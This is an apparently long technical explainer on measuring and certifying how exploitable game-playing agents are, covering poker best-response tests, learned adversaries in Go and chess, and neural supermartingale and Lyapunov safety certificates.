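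Local best response bets too early because it compares betting now with never betting. Take a hand that wins 55% of the time. Going all in immediately against the agent that always calls earns about $(0.55-0.45)\times200=20$ big blinds. But suppose the next card will either raise the chance of winning to 90% or cut it to 20%, with equal probability. Waiting for that card and betting only in the good case earns about $\tfrac12\times(0.9-0.1)\times200=80$ big blinds. Against an agent that sometimes folds, betting early may also make the agent fold before there is much money to win.

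The number of bet sizes available to the adversary matters too. Slumbot lost 4,020 mBB/h when the adversary had two bet sizes in the last two rounds and 3,763 mBB/h when it had 56. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) found in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* that a deeper search also sometimes won less in Leduc poker, because it could exploit an early mistake and so miss the branch where the agent would have made a much bigger one.

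Testers can run several settings and keep the best result, since each gives a valid lower bound. But they have to find good settings by trial and error, and settings that work against one program may not work against another. When Milec and colleagues tested a newer version of Slumbot, waiting two rounds no longer helped. Local best response won 1,388 ± 150 mBB/h, while their own adversary, which replaces the check-and-call assumption with an estimate of the value of optimal play, won 1,774 ± 137.

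### A program with a good result and a large hole

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program called Full Cards, which doesn't group hands. To keep the game small enough to solve, its designers allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and go all in. They also halved the stacks to 100 big blinds. The policy still takes up almost two terabytes.

When the adversary had to use the same four actions, it lost 536 mBB/h. This restricted game is small enough to compute a best response exactly, and that response wins 90 mBB/h. The adversary's result therefore underestimated exploitability by 626 mBB/h and had the wrong sign.

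A negative result like this gives no information about the worst case. Exploitability is never negative, so a lower bound of −536 is weaker than the bound of zero that testers already had.

The adversary probably loses because its calculation assumes no further betting. It calls with a mediocre hand as if it will see the remaining cards for free, but the agent bets again, and the adversary must pay more or give up what it has already put in. A weak agent makes enough mistakes to more than offset these losses. Once agents are good enough that this is no longer true, the test can't be used to rank them. Milec and colleagues tested agents trained with CFR in Leduc poker, where they could also compute exact best responses. After about 34 iterations of training, local best response could no longer make a profit.

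The figure of 90 is exact, but it covers only adversaries that bet the pot or go all in. Local best response won 2,403 mBB/h from the same program when given 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds.

Full Cards has no policy for other bet sizes, so it rounds them to a size its policy covers. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the program calls a pot-sized bet half the time. A bluff of 10 then breaks even. But if the adversary bets 6 and the program treats this as 10, it still folds half the time, and the bluff earns $0.5\times10-0.5\times6=2$ big blinds on average. With a winning hand, the adversary can bet 14 instead, which the program also rounds to 10 and calls just as often, so the adversary wins 4 more big blinds each time it is called.

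Rounding at random between neighbouring sizes reduced the loss only to 1,981 ± 224. The adversary still won 1,849 when, instead of all 56 sizes, it could use only the smallest legal bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all in.

The bound of 90 didn't hold because the model lacked some of the adversary's moves. Leaving out bets that the agent never makes would have been harmless. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, note that a player can get close to optimal with just a few bet sizes of her own, and that professionals usually consider only one or two. But she needs a good response to every bet her opponent might make. A model used for certification therefore has to include all of the adversary's legal moves, even those that no sensible player seems likely to choose.

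### The test that DeepStack passed

DeepStack, a 2017 program, avoids rounding through continual re-solving, which starts each search from the actual pot and bet. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that it beat a group of 33 professionals by 492 mBB/h over 44,852 hands. They also ran local best response against it in four settings. The table shows the adversary's winnings alongside the results for Full Cards.

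| Adversary's options | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Also bet the pot or all in, last two rounds | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes in the second round, then fold or call | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

The bottom two rows are good evidence that DeepStack does not share Full Cards' weakness, since the same adversary with the same bets won heavily against Full Cards and lost to DeepStack. Moravčík and colleagues chose the last setting because DeepStack relies most on its neural networks in the second round, and the adversary did not beat it there either.

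They caution that these results don't prove DeepStack flawless, only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search. The top row shows why this caution is needed, since the two programs would have looked equally safe if testers had tried only folding and calling. No one knows whether a fifth setting, or a different kind of adversary, would exploit DeepStack the way unusual bets exploited Full Cards.

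Moravčík and colleagues prove an upper bound on exploitability for their general method. The bound shrinks as the neural network becomes more accurate and the solver runs longer. But to play at human speed, DeepStack limits its lookahead to two or three bet sizes besides all in, and they say this voids the guarantee.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good results against ordinary opponents either. Zarick and colleagues built their own version of DeepStack, which beat local best response by 536 ± 68 mBB/h (by coincidence, the same figure as for Full Cards) but lost to Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mBB/h over 150,000 hands. The margins are single standard errors, so the loss may be bad luck, but it shows no sign of the large win that the first result might suggest.

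Researchers still use local best response. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a no-limit program that treats bet sizes as continuous, so its training includes many different bets. The program plays about level with Slumbot, and local best response scores −1,622.7 ± 158.9 against it, presumably in mBB/h. An adversary that folded every hand would lose at most 750. Local best response was therefore far from a best response to this program, and its heavy losses reflect the adversary's weakness more than how much the program could lose.

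## Training an adversary to approximate the best response

Local best response works only in poker-like games, and it loses to strong programs because it makes a fixed assumption about the rest of the hand. A more general approach is to freeze the agent, train a reinforcement learning adversary against it, and measure how much the adversary wins. Because the agent is frozen, the adversary faces an MDP or a POMDP, so testers can use standard learning methods.

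The learned adversary's average winnings are a lower bound on the best-response value. Averaging these winnings over both seats cancels the game value and gives a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues call this bound approximate exploitability. How close it is to the true exploitability depends on how well the adversary was trained.

### How a learner can stop too early

Many learning methods build on the Bellman equation. Let $Q(s,b)$ be the learner's current estimate of what action $b$ is worth in situation $s$. After each move, the learner sees its payoff $r$ and the next situation $s'$, and corrects the estimate slightly:

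$$Q(s,b)\leftarrow Q(s,b)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{b'}Q(s',b')-Q(s,b)\Big].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. This method uses only the results of played games, so it doesn't need the table of transition probabilities that value iteration requires.

Suppose an intruder uses it with $\alpha=0.1$ against the guard with two alert levels. She has learned to try door 2 on low alert and either door on high alert, which gets her in 85% of the time. To find anything better, she has to try actions that currently look worse, so she picks one action in ten at random. She waits on high alert in about one game in a hundred. Waiting is worth 0.68 to her at this stage, but if her estimate for it starts at zero, she has to wait about 13 times before the estimate rises above the 0.5 she gets from trying a door. That takes more than a thousand games. A tester who stopped after 500 games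 would probably report 0.85, when the true best-response value is 0.921.

More training solves the problem here. It probably wouldn't in the parity game described earlier, because an adversary that counts the wrong set of positions wins half the time, no matter how close that set is to the right one.

In large games, a neural network replaces the table of estimates so that the learner can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. A common version is the deep Q-network (DQN), which also stores past moves and learns from them repeatedly. The network's errors are another reason the learned adversary may fall short of a best response.

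Chance affects training too, through the network's initial weights and the moves the learner tries. If one training run in five finds a weakness, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and ten independent runs all miss it about 11% of the time. Testers can therefore train several adversaries, possibly with different methods, and use the strongest.

The strongest version of the adversary then has to play fresh games. Suppose testers save 20 versions, try each for 100 games, and report the best result. If every version really wins half its games, the best of the 20 will still score about 59% by luck, so that figure isn't a valid lower bound on the best response's win rate. The testers can get a valid one by having the chosen version play another few thousand games and subtracting a small margin of error from its new win rate.

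### Looking ahead with the agent's own policy

Timbers and colleagues built a stronger learner called ISMCTS-BR (information set Monte Carlo tree search best response). Its design follows AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each move, both programs simulate many possible continuations. AlphaZero simulates an opponent that plays like itself, while ISMCTS-BR simulates one that follows the frozen agent's policy.

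In poker, the adversary can't see the agent's cards, so each simulation starts by drawing a hand for the agent. Like local best response, the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of every hand. The agent described earlier bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, so after it bets, three quarters of the simulations should give it a strong hand.

Getting these proportions wrong can make the search choose the wrong action. Suppose the pot now holds 20 big blinds, calling costs 10, and the adversary beats only the weak hands. Calling is worth $0.25\times20-0.75\times10=-2.5$ big blinds. If the simulations used strong and weak hands equally often, calling would appear to be worth $+5$, and running more simulations wouldn't correct this. The standard form of this search doesn't sample from the exact probabilities, and Timbers and colleagues note that it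 fails to converge to a best response.

After drawing a hand, the program plays the simulated game forward. On the agent's turns, it takes a move from the agent's policy. On the adversary's turns, it has to divide its effort between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. In its usual form, the rule for this picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar Q(s,b)+c\,P(s,b)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,b)}.$$

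$\bar Q(s,b)$ is the average result of action $b$, $P(s,b)$ is a neural network's initial estimate of how likely $b$ is to be the right move, and $c$ is a constant. $N(s)$ and $N(s,b)$ count how many times the search has reached this situation and tried $b$ there. Suppose betting has averaged 0.4 over 30 tries and checking 0.3 over 5 tries, the network rates them equally likely, and $c=1$. Betting scores about 0.50 and checking 0.79, so the search tries checking next. Each further try shrinks checking's bonus, so if checking keeps averaging 0.3, the search returns to betting.

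When a simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and uses the network to estimate its value instead of playing to the end. It then updates the averages along the path and starts again with a new hand. After the simulations, the adversary chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each move.

The network learns from the finished games. Training reduces the loss

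$$\ell=(z-\hat v)^2-\sum_b q(b)\log p(b)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game and $\hat v$ is the network's prediction of it. The share of the search devoted to action $b$ is $q(b)$, and $p(b)$ is the probability that the network gave it beforehand. The last term, with a small constant $\lambda$, discourages large network weights $\theta$. The network therefore learns both to predict results and to suggest the moves that the search would favour, which gives the next search a better starting point.

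ISMCTS-BR searches more than one move ahead and learns what usually happens afterwards, so unlike local best response, it can play games without betting.

If the agent is slow, testers can use a faster imitation of it in the simulations. A poor imitation will weaken the adversary, but it can't inflate the estimate as long as the adversary plays the measured games against the real agent. The method needs a list of hidden states short enough to keep in memory. The 1,326 hands in hold'em fit easily, but Stratego has far too many possible arrangements of hidden pieces.

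Training the adversary takes a lot of compute. In each experiment, Timbers and colleagues used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network. They trained the network for 100,000 steps, with 2,048 examples per step.

### Results in games with known answers

In small games, testers can compare a learned adversary with an exact best response. The percentages below show how much of the exact NashConv the learned adversary achieved against agents that move at random and agents that play a CFR+ policy, which is still exploitable after only ten rounds of self-play. They come from the version of the paper that Timbers and colleagues published at the IJCAI conference in 2022, since the tables in some preprints differ.

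| Game | Random agent | CFR+ agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | not listed |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, Glasses map | 99% | 94.9% |
| Scotland Yard, War Museum map | 96% | 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, Queen Mary's Garden map | 98% | 99.6% |
| Scotland Yard, Kennington Double map | 99% | 97.6% |
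| Limit hold'em | 90% | not listed |

Scotland Yard is a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive. The four maps are small and were made for this test. A preprint of the paper gives a range of 85% to nearly 100% for Leduc poker and Liar's Dice.

The second column of results is more informative, because a random agent makes so many mistakes that almost any sensible opponent gains a lot. The learned adversary also won essentially all its games against a random Go player, which is little evidence of how it would do against a good one. Timbers and colleagues report that their estimates stayed close to the exact values when CFR+ ran for longer. But percentages become less useful as the agent approaches optimal play, because a tiny absolute error can be a large share of the little there is to win.

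In limit hold'em, the learned adversary can also be compared with local best response. Timbers and colleagues give the sum over both seats, so the figures here are half of theirs, in mBB/h:

| Agent | Learned adversary | Local best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,135 | 1,155 | 1,165 |
| Plays at random | 3,980 | 2,845 | 4,400 |

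Local best response does slightly better against the agent that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right for this agent. The assumption is wrong for random play, where local best response finds only 65% of the loss. The no-limit results are similar. The learned adversary wins 49.7 big blinds per hand from an agent that always calls, and local best response wins 49.0. Against an agent that calls or raises with equal probability, the learned adversary wins 47.9 and local best response wins 24.4.

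The learned adversary did worse against agents that always raise. It achieved 89% of the exact value in limit hold'em and 77% in no-limit. The no-limit percentage may be too low because it compares the result with an upper limit of 50 big blinds per hand rather than a computed best response.

When the exact best response can be computed, there is little reason to train an adversary except to check the training method. According to the preprint, learning a response in Leduc poker took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the 30 microseconds needed for the exact one. Such checks are useful, and Timbers and colleagues say they found the simple poker agents particularly helpful while developing the method.

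### A large miss in no-limit poker

High percentages in small games don't guarantee a good estimate in a large one. Timbers and colleagues also trained their adversary against a reproduction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, built with data and advice from its developer. The adversary could fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, and it won 1,259 mBB/h.

This is better than the 763 mBB/h that local best response, with 56 bet sizes available in every round, won from the original program. But local best response won 4,020 mBB/h when it checked or called for two rounds and then bet the pot or went all in. Timbers and colleagues note that this figure relied on hand-tuning, while their own adversary was not restricted in this way.

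The learned adversary could check and call for two rounds and make every bet behind the figure of 4,020, so a true best response with the same four actions would win at least 4,020 from the original Slumbot. If the reproduction plays much like the original, the learned adversary won less than a third of what a best response would win. Further training might have helped, but its result of 1,259 doesn't by itself show how much more a best response would have won.

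### From 20% to 90% in Go

The Go experiments show even more clearly how much the estimate depends on training. Timbers and colleagues trained two Go agents in the style of AlphaZero. One agent's network learned to judge positions from the final results of games, and the other's from its own judgement 25 steps later. The first agent won only 23% of its games against the second, but the learned adversary won about 20% of its games against the first and about 40% against the second.

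Timbers and colleagues conclude that the first agent is less exploitable, even though it is the weaker player. But as with Slumbot and Act1, two lower bounds can't establish which agent is less exploitable.

They then changed how the adversary trained. Both agents run 800 simulations before each move in normal play, and they play worse with fewer. The adversary started against an agent limited to one simulation, so that it could win some games early on. It then faced agents with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations, keeping what it had learned each time. The estimates rose to around 90%.

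The earlier estimates of 20% and 40% were so low because the adversary had started against opponents too strong for it to learn from efficiently. The agents themselves had not become weaker. A developer who had seen only the earlier estimates might reasonably have thought that the agents would lose a minority of games in the worst case.

The adversary managed this with an imperfect model of its opponent. It simulated the agent's replies using only the agent's policy network, because running a full search for each one would have been very slow. In the measured games, the agent also used search.

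### An unbeaten chess agent

In a preprint of the same paper, a chess adversary beat an agent saved after 50,000 batches of training but not one saved after 100,000, even though the later agent's policy network was weak. The preprint's explanation is that the adversary had too few winning games to learn from.

If the adversary loses every training game, its network learns to predict a loss from every position and has no basis for choosing one move over another. For example, if an untrained adversary wins one game in a million, it has only about a 10% chance of winning at least once in 100,000 training games. If it never wins, the tester reports the same result as they would for a perfect agent.

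Given the Go results, it is hard to treat this as evidence that the later chess agent was safe. In Go, training the adversary in stages turned a modest success into a large one. An adversary that never wins probably needs easier opponents even more.

### Is exploitability too crude for chess?

Some would object that exploitability isn't a very useful measure for games like chess, which have no chance events or hidden information. If the agent always plays the same move in the same position, an adversary who has found one winning line can repeat it in every game. The best-response value is then a certain win, draw or loss. Most chess programs presumably have a losing line somewhere, so an exact calculation would give nearly all of them the same score, from beginners' programs to the strongest.

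Timbers and colleagues answer that the learning process provides a finer measure, because it shows how hard the weakness was to find. They compare two Leduc poker agents with almost equal exploitability, one that always folds (1) and a CFR+ policy after seven rounds of self-play (1.01). The training curves show that the CFR+ policy is much harder to exploit, since betting every time is enough to beat the folding agent but not the CFR+ policy.

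The difficulty of finding a weakness seems to be a reasonable way to compare agents when their adversaries are trained by the same method. It also matters in practice if an attacker can play only a few games against the agent before someone notices. But the difficulty depends on the training method as well as the agent, as the Go experiments show, and a better method can make a hard-to-find weakness easy to find. Once someone has published a winning line of play, other attackers may not need to train at all. A customer who needs a bound on the worst case therefore can't use this difficulty as a substitute.

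### A bluffing game with two or three players

Later studies often use much simpler learners. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) presents Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Each player holds some hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. The next player makes a higher bid or challenges. If everyone challenges, the bidder can let the bid stand or raise it once. If the final bid is correct, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent, and otherwise loses one unit to each. In the smallest version, every player has three digits from 1 to 3.

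Solly learned by playing against itself. To estimate its exploitability, Dewey and colleagues froze it and trained a separate DQN adversary for each seat, for a million steps each. They switched off random exploration for the tests, since a best response doesn't need it. They reported the average of the last ten tests, each with 1,000 rounds, rather than the best result, which could have been high by luck.

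Here are the results for the smallest two-player game, with the standard errors:

| Solly's opponent | Rounds | Opponent's gain per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | −19 ± 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | −9 ± 3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 4 ± 10 |
| Learned adversary | 1,000 | 12 ± 3 |

GPT-4.1 and o3 are OpenAI language models, and the human players had decades of experience, some of it playing for high stakes on Wall Street. They played too few rounds to show whether Solly had a weakness of this size. The learned adversary found one and won 0.12 per round, and a true best response may win more.

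An exact answer is probably computable in this case. The two-player game has 18 possible bids, which by a rough count allow fewer than 200 million bidding sequences, and each player has only ten distinct hands if the order of the digits is ignored. The public-tree method used for limit hold'em has handled much larger games.

The three-player game is far larger, with about $10^{17}$ states by Dewey and colleagues' estimate. In this game, one adversary played against two copies of Solly. It won an average of about 1.0 per round against a Solly that had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against the later versions. It could have averaged at most 2, by winning every round with a successful bid. Three copies of Solly would average zero across the seats, so a player gains about 0.25 per round on average by switching from a later Solly's policy to the adversary's.

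Dewey and colleagues take the decline from 1.0 to 0.25 as a sign that Solly became harder to exploit, which is certainly true for this adversary. They also tried an adversary with hidden layers four times as large, and it won no more. This makes it less likely that the first adversary's network was too small, but Solly could still have a weakness that DQN is bad at finding with either network.

They state that the adversary's result is a lower bound and that a better exploiter might exist. But they then describe Solly as "equally difficult to exploit regardless of the player order", because the adversaries won similar amounts from all three seats. Similar lower bounds don't establish this, since a better adversary might win 0.3 in one seat and 0.6 in another. Timbers and colleagues made the same inference when they compared their two Go agents.

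The three-player estimate also covers only one adversary at a time. When Solly played against two copies of o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect unintended collusion. The two models bid in the same predictable way, so one model's bids revealed a lot about its hand to the other. Two adversaries trained to cooperate might do much more damage to Solly, but an experiment with one adversary and two copies of Solly can't measure that damage.

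Work on much larger populations often has the same limit. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) plan for thousands of identical agents, each affected by the others only through the overall distribution of their states. One agent that changes its policy hardly affects this distribution, so it faces almost the same environment as before. They prove that their planned policy is approximately an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ agents, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 would cut the error to a tenth. The theorem limits only what a single agent can gain by deviating. It doesn't cover a thousand agents changing their policies together, which could shift the whole distribution.

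## What would turn a low estimate into a guarantee

Suppose testers train an adversary against a frozen agent, and it wins only 2% of its games. They would like to conclude that no adversary can win much more than that. The conclusion follows if five premises hold:

1. The agent they tested is the one its developers deploy.
2. Their model of the game contains every move an adversary can make.
3. The policies their adversary could have learned include a nearly best response.
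4. Training found such a policy.
5. The 2% they measured is close to that policy's true win rate.

Published tests have run into trouble with each of these, and playing more games settles only the last one.

### Checking the premises

The adversary in the Diplomacy test described earlier trained against a network that imitated the agent SearchBot, so the result strictly applies only to the imitation. Testers can avoid this by running the deployed program itself, with the same settings and, if it plays under a time limit, on the same hardware. An agent that searches before each move needs a further check, because an earlier search can affect the policy it computes later in the same game. *Student of Games* therefore reports a minimum and a maximum exploitability for its agent, which give an accurate estimate if they are close together.

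The poker program Full Cards did well in a model of the game with four actions but lost heavily to bets that the model left out. Testers can check a poker model against the rules of the game, but they have no such rules for a robot's surroundings. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes how to test the model while the deployed system runs.

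In one of their examples, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01, but each step has a 25% chance of slipping back by the same distance. The distance to the target therefore falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot arrives. But the real ground may have a slope that makes it slip more often. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on slips. It can bet so that each slip multiplies its wealth by 1.75 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.75. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 100. If the probability of a slip really is 25%, the average factor is exactly 1, so the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the robot runs. If the probability were 50% throughout, the alarm would come after about 35 steps on average.

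This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. An adversary could behave exactly as the model predicts for a month before doing something new, and the monitor would have no evidence against the model during that month. An alarm also doesn't prove that the robot will fail. A slip probability of 30% violates the certificate, but the robot still moves forward on average.

Even with the right agent and the right model, the adversary may be unable to represent a good response. Local best response, for example, always assumes that nobody bets again. An adversary that sees only part of the situation may need the whole history, so its network should have memory. Testers can also try a larger network, as Dewey and colleagues did against Solly, but an unchanged result is only weak evidence that size wasn't the problem.

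Training can also fail to find a policy that the network could represent, as it did in Go until Timbers and colleagues trained their adversary in stages. The usual check is to run the same training method against agents with known exploitability. Testers could also plant a weakness in a copy of the agent and see whether training finds it. Passing either check shows that the method can find some weaknesses, but the agent's worst one may be harder to find.

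Finally, the measured gain may be partly luck, like the small loss that Lanctot and colleagues measured for a program that throws at random. More games do reduce this error. If an adversary loses 400 fresh games in a row, its true win rate is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to that adversary, however many games it plays.

A proven upper bound covers even adversaries that nobody has trained, so it does not depend on the premises about training. It still depends on the premises about the agent and the model, as the guard's certificate did.

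### Learned functions over continuous states

The guard's certificate was a function $U$ that assigned a value to each state and satisfied one inequality for each action in each state. A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list its states. Researchers instead represent the function with a neural network and prove the inequalities for whole regions of states at once.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, prove that a neural policy reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region first, with probability at least $\rho$. Their certificate is a function $V$, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, which is never negative and meets three conditions:

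- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever $V$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, it falls by at least some fixed amount per step on average.

If $\rho=0.99$, for example, $V$ would have to climb from at most 1 to at least 100 before the agent could enter the unsafe region. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, since otherwise its average would have risen. Multiplying $V$ by $1-\rho$ gives the same kind of bound as the guard's $U$. Because $V$ falls steadily on average, the agent also can't wander forever without reaching the goal.

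To check the last condition, a verifier divides the state space into small cells and tests the centre of each one, with a safety margin to cover the rest of the cell. The margin is the cell's size times a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how steeply the quantities involved can change. If a cell fails only because of the margin, the verifier splits it into smaller cells. If the centre itself violates a condition, the verifier sends it to the learning program as a counterexample, and training continues.

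Proving a high probability this way takes a lot of computation. To prove 99.9999%, $V$ must rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe region, so it must be very steep somewhere, and the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues use the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. In a worked example with $\rho=0.9999$, this makes the cells more than 60 times wider in each direction, so a two-dimensional system needs about 3,600 times fewer cells.

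With this change and tighter Lipschitz constants, they proved 99.9999% for four two-dimensional systems, averaging less than three minutes each. Their version of the earlier method, with a limit of 30 minutes, reached 99.9% on the easiest system, 80% on two others and nothing on the fourth. On two three-dimensional systems, the new method reached 99.9999% and 99.99% in under ten minutes. On a four-dimensional system, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. Higher dimensions are harder because they need more cells. At 1,000 cells per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs a million cells and a four-dimensional one needs a trillion, so this method is far from handling a policy that acts on camera images.

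The certificate also may not apply to the agent that the testers started with, because the learning program adjusts the policy as well as $V$ when the verifier finds a counterexample. That suits a developer who wants a safe controller, but an auditor with a frozen agent could adjust only $V$, so the search for a certificate would probably fail more often.

A bigger limitation for certification against adversaries is that the third condition averages over random disturbances with a known distribution. It covers wind that is equally likely to blow left or right, but not an opponent who always pushes the drone towards a wall. To cover such an opponent, the inequality has to hold for every push she is allowed to make, just as the guard's inequalities hold for every action of the intruder.

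Most successors also assume random noise. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that change continuously in time. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers more complicated requirements, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station, for systems whose motion follows polynomial equations. A system can satisfy such a requirement without having a certificate of this kind, so a failed search doesn't show that the agent is unsafe.

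Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, suggest an easier way to find the function. Many reinforcement learning programs already estimate a value function, which gives the expected reward from each state. Abate and colleagues prove that, if the reward is suitable and the policy meets its requirement with probability 1, subtracting the value function from a constant gives a certificate, which then only has to be checked. They have tested this only on a small grid world, where they could compute the value function exactly. A neural network's estimate would contain errors, and it is unclear how often it would pass the check.

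### Disturbances chosen by an adversary

Some recent work does allow worst-case disturbances. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If it keeps falling, the system settles down. The function must fall under every disturbance up to a given size, which may depend on the system's state. The six test systems include an inverted pendulum, a two-dimensional quadrotor and a robot arm.

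Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and a certificate on states where the required inequality fails. After training, a separate program tries to prove the inequality over a whole region, splitting it into smaller pieces where necessary. The certified regions are up to 78 times larger than those of a more traditional method they derived for comparison. This figure measures how many starting conditions the proof covers, not how close the bound is to the true worst case. Both of these 2026 methods produce their own controller, so neither directly tests an existing agent.

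Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, get bounds on both sides from a single learned function. They consider a game between a controller and a disturbance over a fixed period. The value of a state is the smallest distance to danger during that period if both sides play optimally, and a value of zero or less means that the system gets into danger. A network learns this function by trying to satisfy the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. A solver then searches for any point where the network's error at the end of the period exceeds $\epsilon_1$, or where its error in the equation exceeds $\epsilon_2$. If there are none, the true value $V^*$ with time $T-t$ remaining satisfies

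$$V_\theta-\epsilon\;\le\;V^*\;\le\;V_\theta+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2(T-t),$$

where $V_\theta$ is the network's estimate. Suppose $\epsilon_1=0.01$, $\epsilon_2=0.02$ and one second remains, so that $\epsilon=0.03$. If the network estimates a distance of 0.05, the true distance is at least 0.02 and the state is safe. An estimate of 0.02 would leave the question open.

This is the game value, which assumes a perfect controller. To certify a particular agent, one would have to replace the best possible control in the equation with the agent's policy. Solanki and colleagues also work through a very simple example, with a position, a velocity and no disturbance. Their solver can handle complicated formulas, but no method can decide all questions of this type, and the networks have to be small.

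*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates from MDPs to turn-based games with an adversary and finitely many states. The certificate proves that a system stays in a safe region with at least a stated probability, whatever the adversary does. A single frozen agent needs only an MDP certificate, but the new kind covers a whole set of agent policies, so developers could change the agent after the test and keep the guarantee as long as the new policy stays within the set. The only implementation so far is a proof-of-concept program.

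### Exploring only part of a game tree

Poker and board games have discrete states, but far too many to explore in full. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows that a proof can leave much of the game tree unexplored. The method treats each unexplored branch as an end point with a lowest and a highest possible payoff. To get an upper bound on the adversary's payoff in the full game, a tester gives her the highest payoff at every such point and computes an ordinary best response in the explored part. Using the lowest payoffs instead gives a lower bound.

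Suppose the adversary has three opening moves in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The tester has explored everything after the first move and found it is worth 0.4 to her. The second leads to an unexplored branch where the rules cap her payoff at 0.3. After the third, the agent has a 0.95 probability of choosing an explored branch worth 0.3 and a 0.05 probability of choosing an unexplored one. The unexplored branch is worth at most 1, so the third move is worth at most $0.95\times0.3+0.05\times1=0.335$. The best-response value is therefore exactly 0.4, whatever the two unexplored branches contain.

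The check takes time proportional to the size of the explored part, and the bound covers every adversary in the full game. The bound holds however the agent plays in the unexplored branches, so testers don't have to query the agent there.

Zhang and Sandholm's program solves a game by repeating two steps. It first computes optimal policies for the explored part of the game, with each player assuming the best about unexplored branches. It then explores the unexplored branches that these policies can reach, and stops when there are none. The table shows how much of each game the program explored before finding an exact solution, and how much of the tree remains in the proof after the unnecessary parts are removed.

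| Game | Nodes in the tree | Explored | Needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, bids visible | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, random prize order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc poker has no limit on the number of raises, so its full tree is infinite. The table counts only nodes with at most 12 raises in a row, and the program never had to search beyond these.

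The savings are largest when players see everything. If such a game has no chance events and lasts ten moves in total, with ten options at each move, it has $10^{10}$ endings, but a proof needs only around $10^5$ of them. The proof must cover every reply to the moves a player makes, but can skip the positions that follow moves that player would never make. Hidden information and chance make proofs larger. In repeated matching pennies, a game of guessing which side of a coin the opponent has chosen, Zhang and Sandholm prove that a nearly exact certificate must contain almost the whole game tree if only one player sees the earlier results. They also prove that finding a certificate close to the smallest possible size is NP-hard.

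The largest game in the table is still tiny compared with limit hold'em. The explored share falls as the games grow, from 27.5% with four cards to 13.3% with six in ordinary Goofspiel, but even 1% of limit hold'em would be about $9\times10^{15}$ states.

Trained agents pose another problem. The program certifies policies it has computed itself, which give many moves a probability of exactly zero, so the proof can ignore everything after those moves. A neural network usually gives every legal move at least a small probability, so each unexplored branch adds a little to the upper bound, and thousands of branches can add a lot. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest part of the tree that would certify a given policy. One search for later work found no successor to their method, so the question may still be open.

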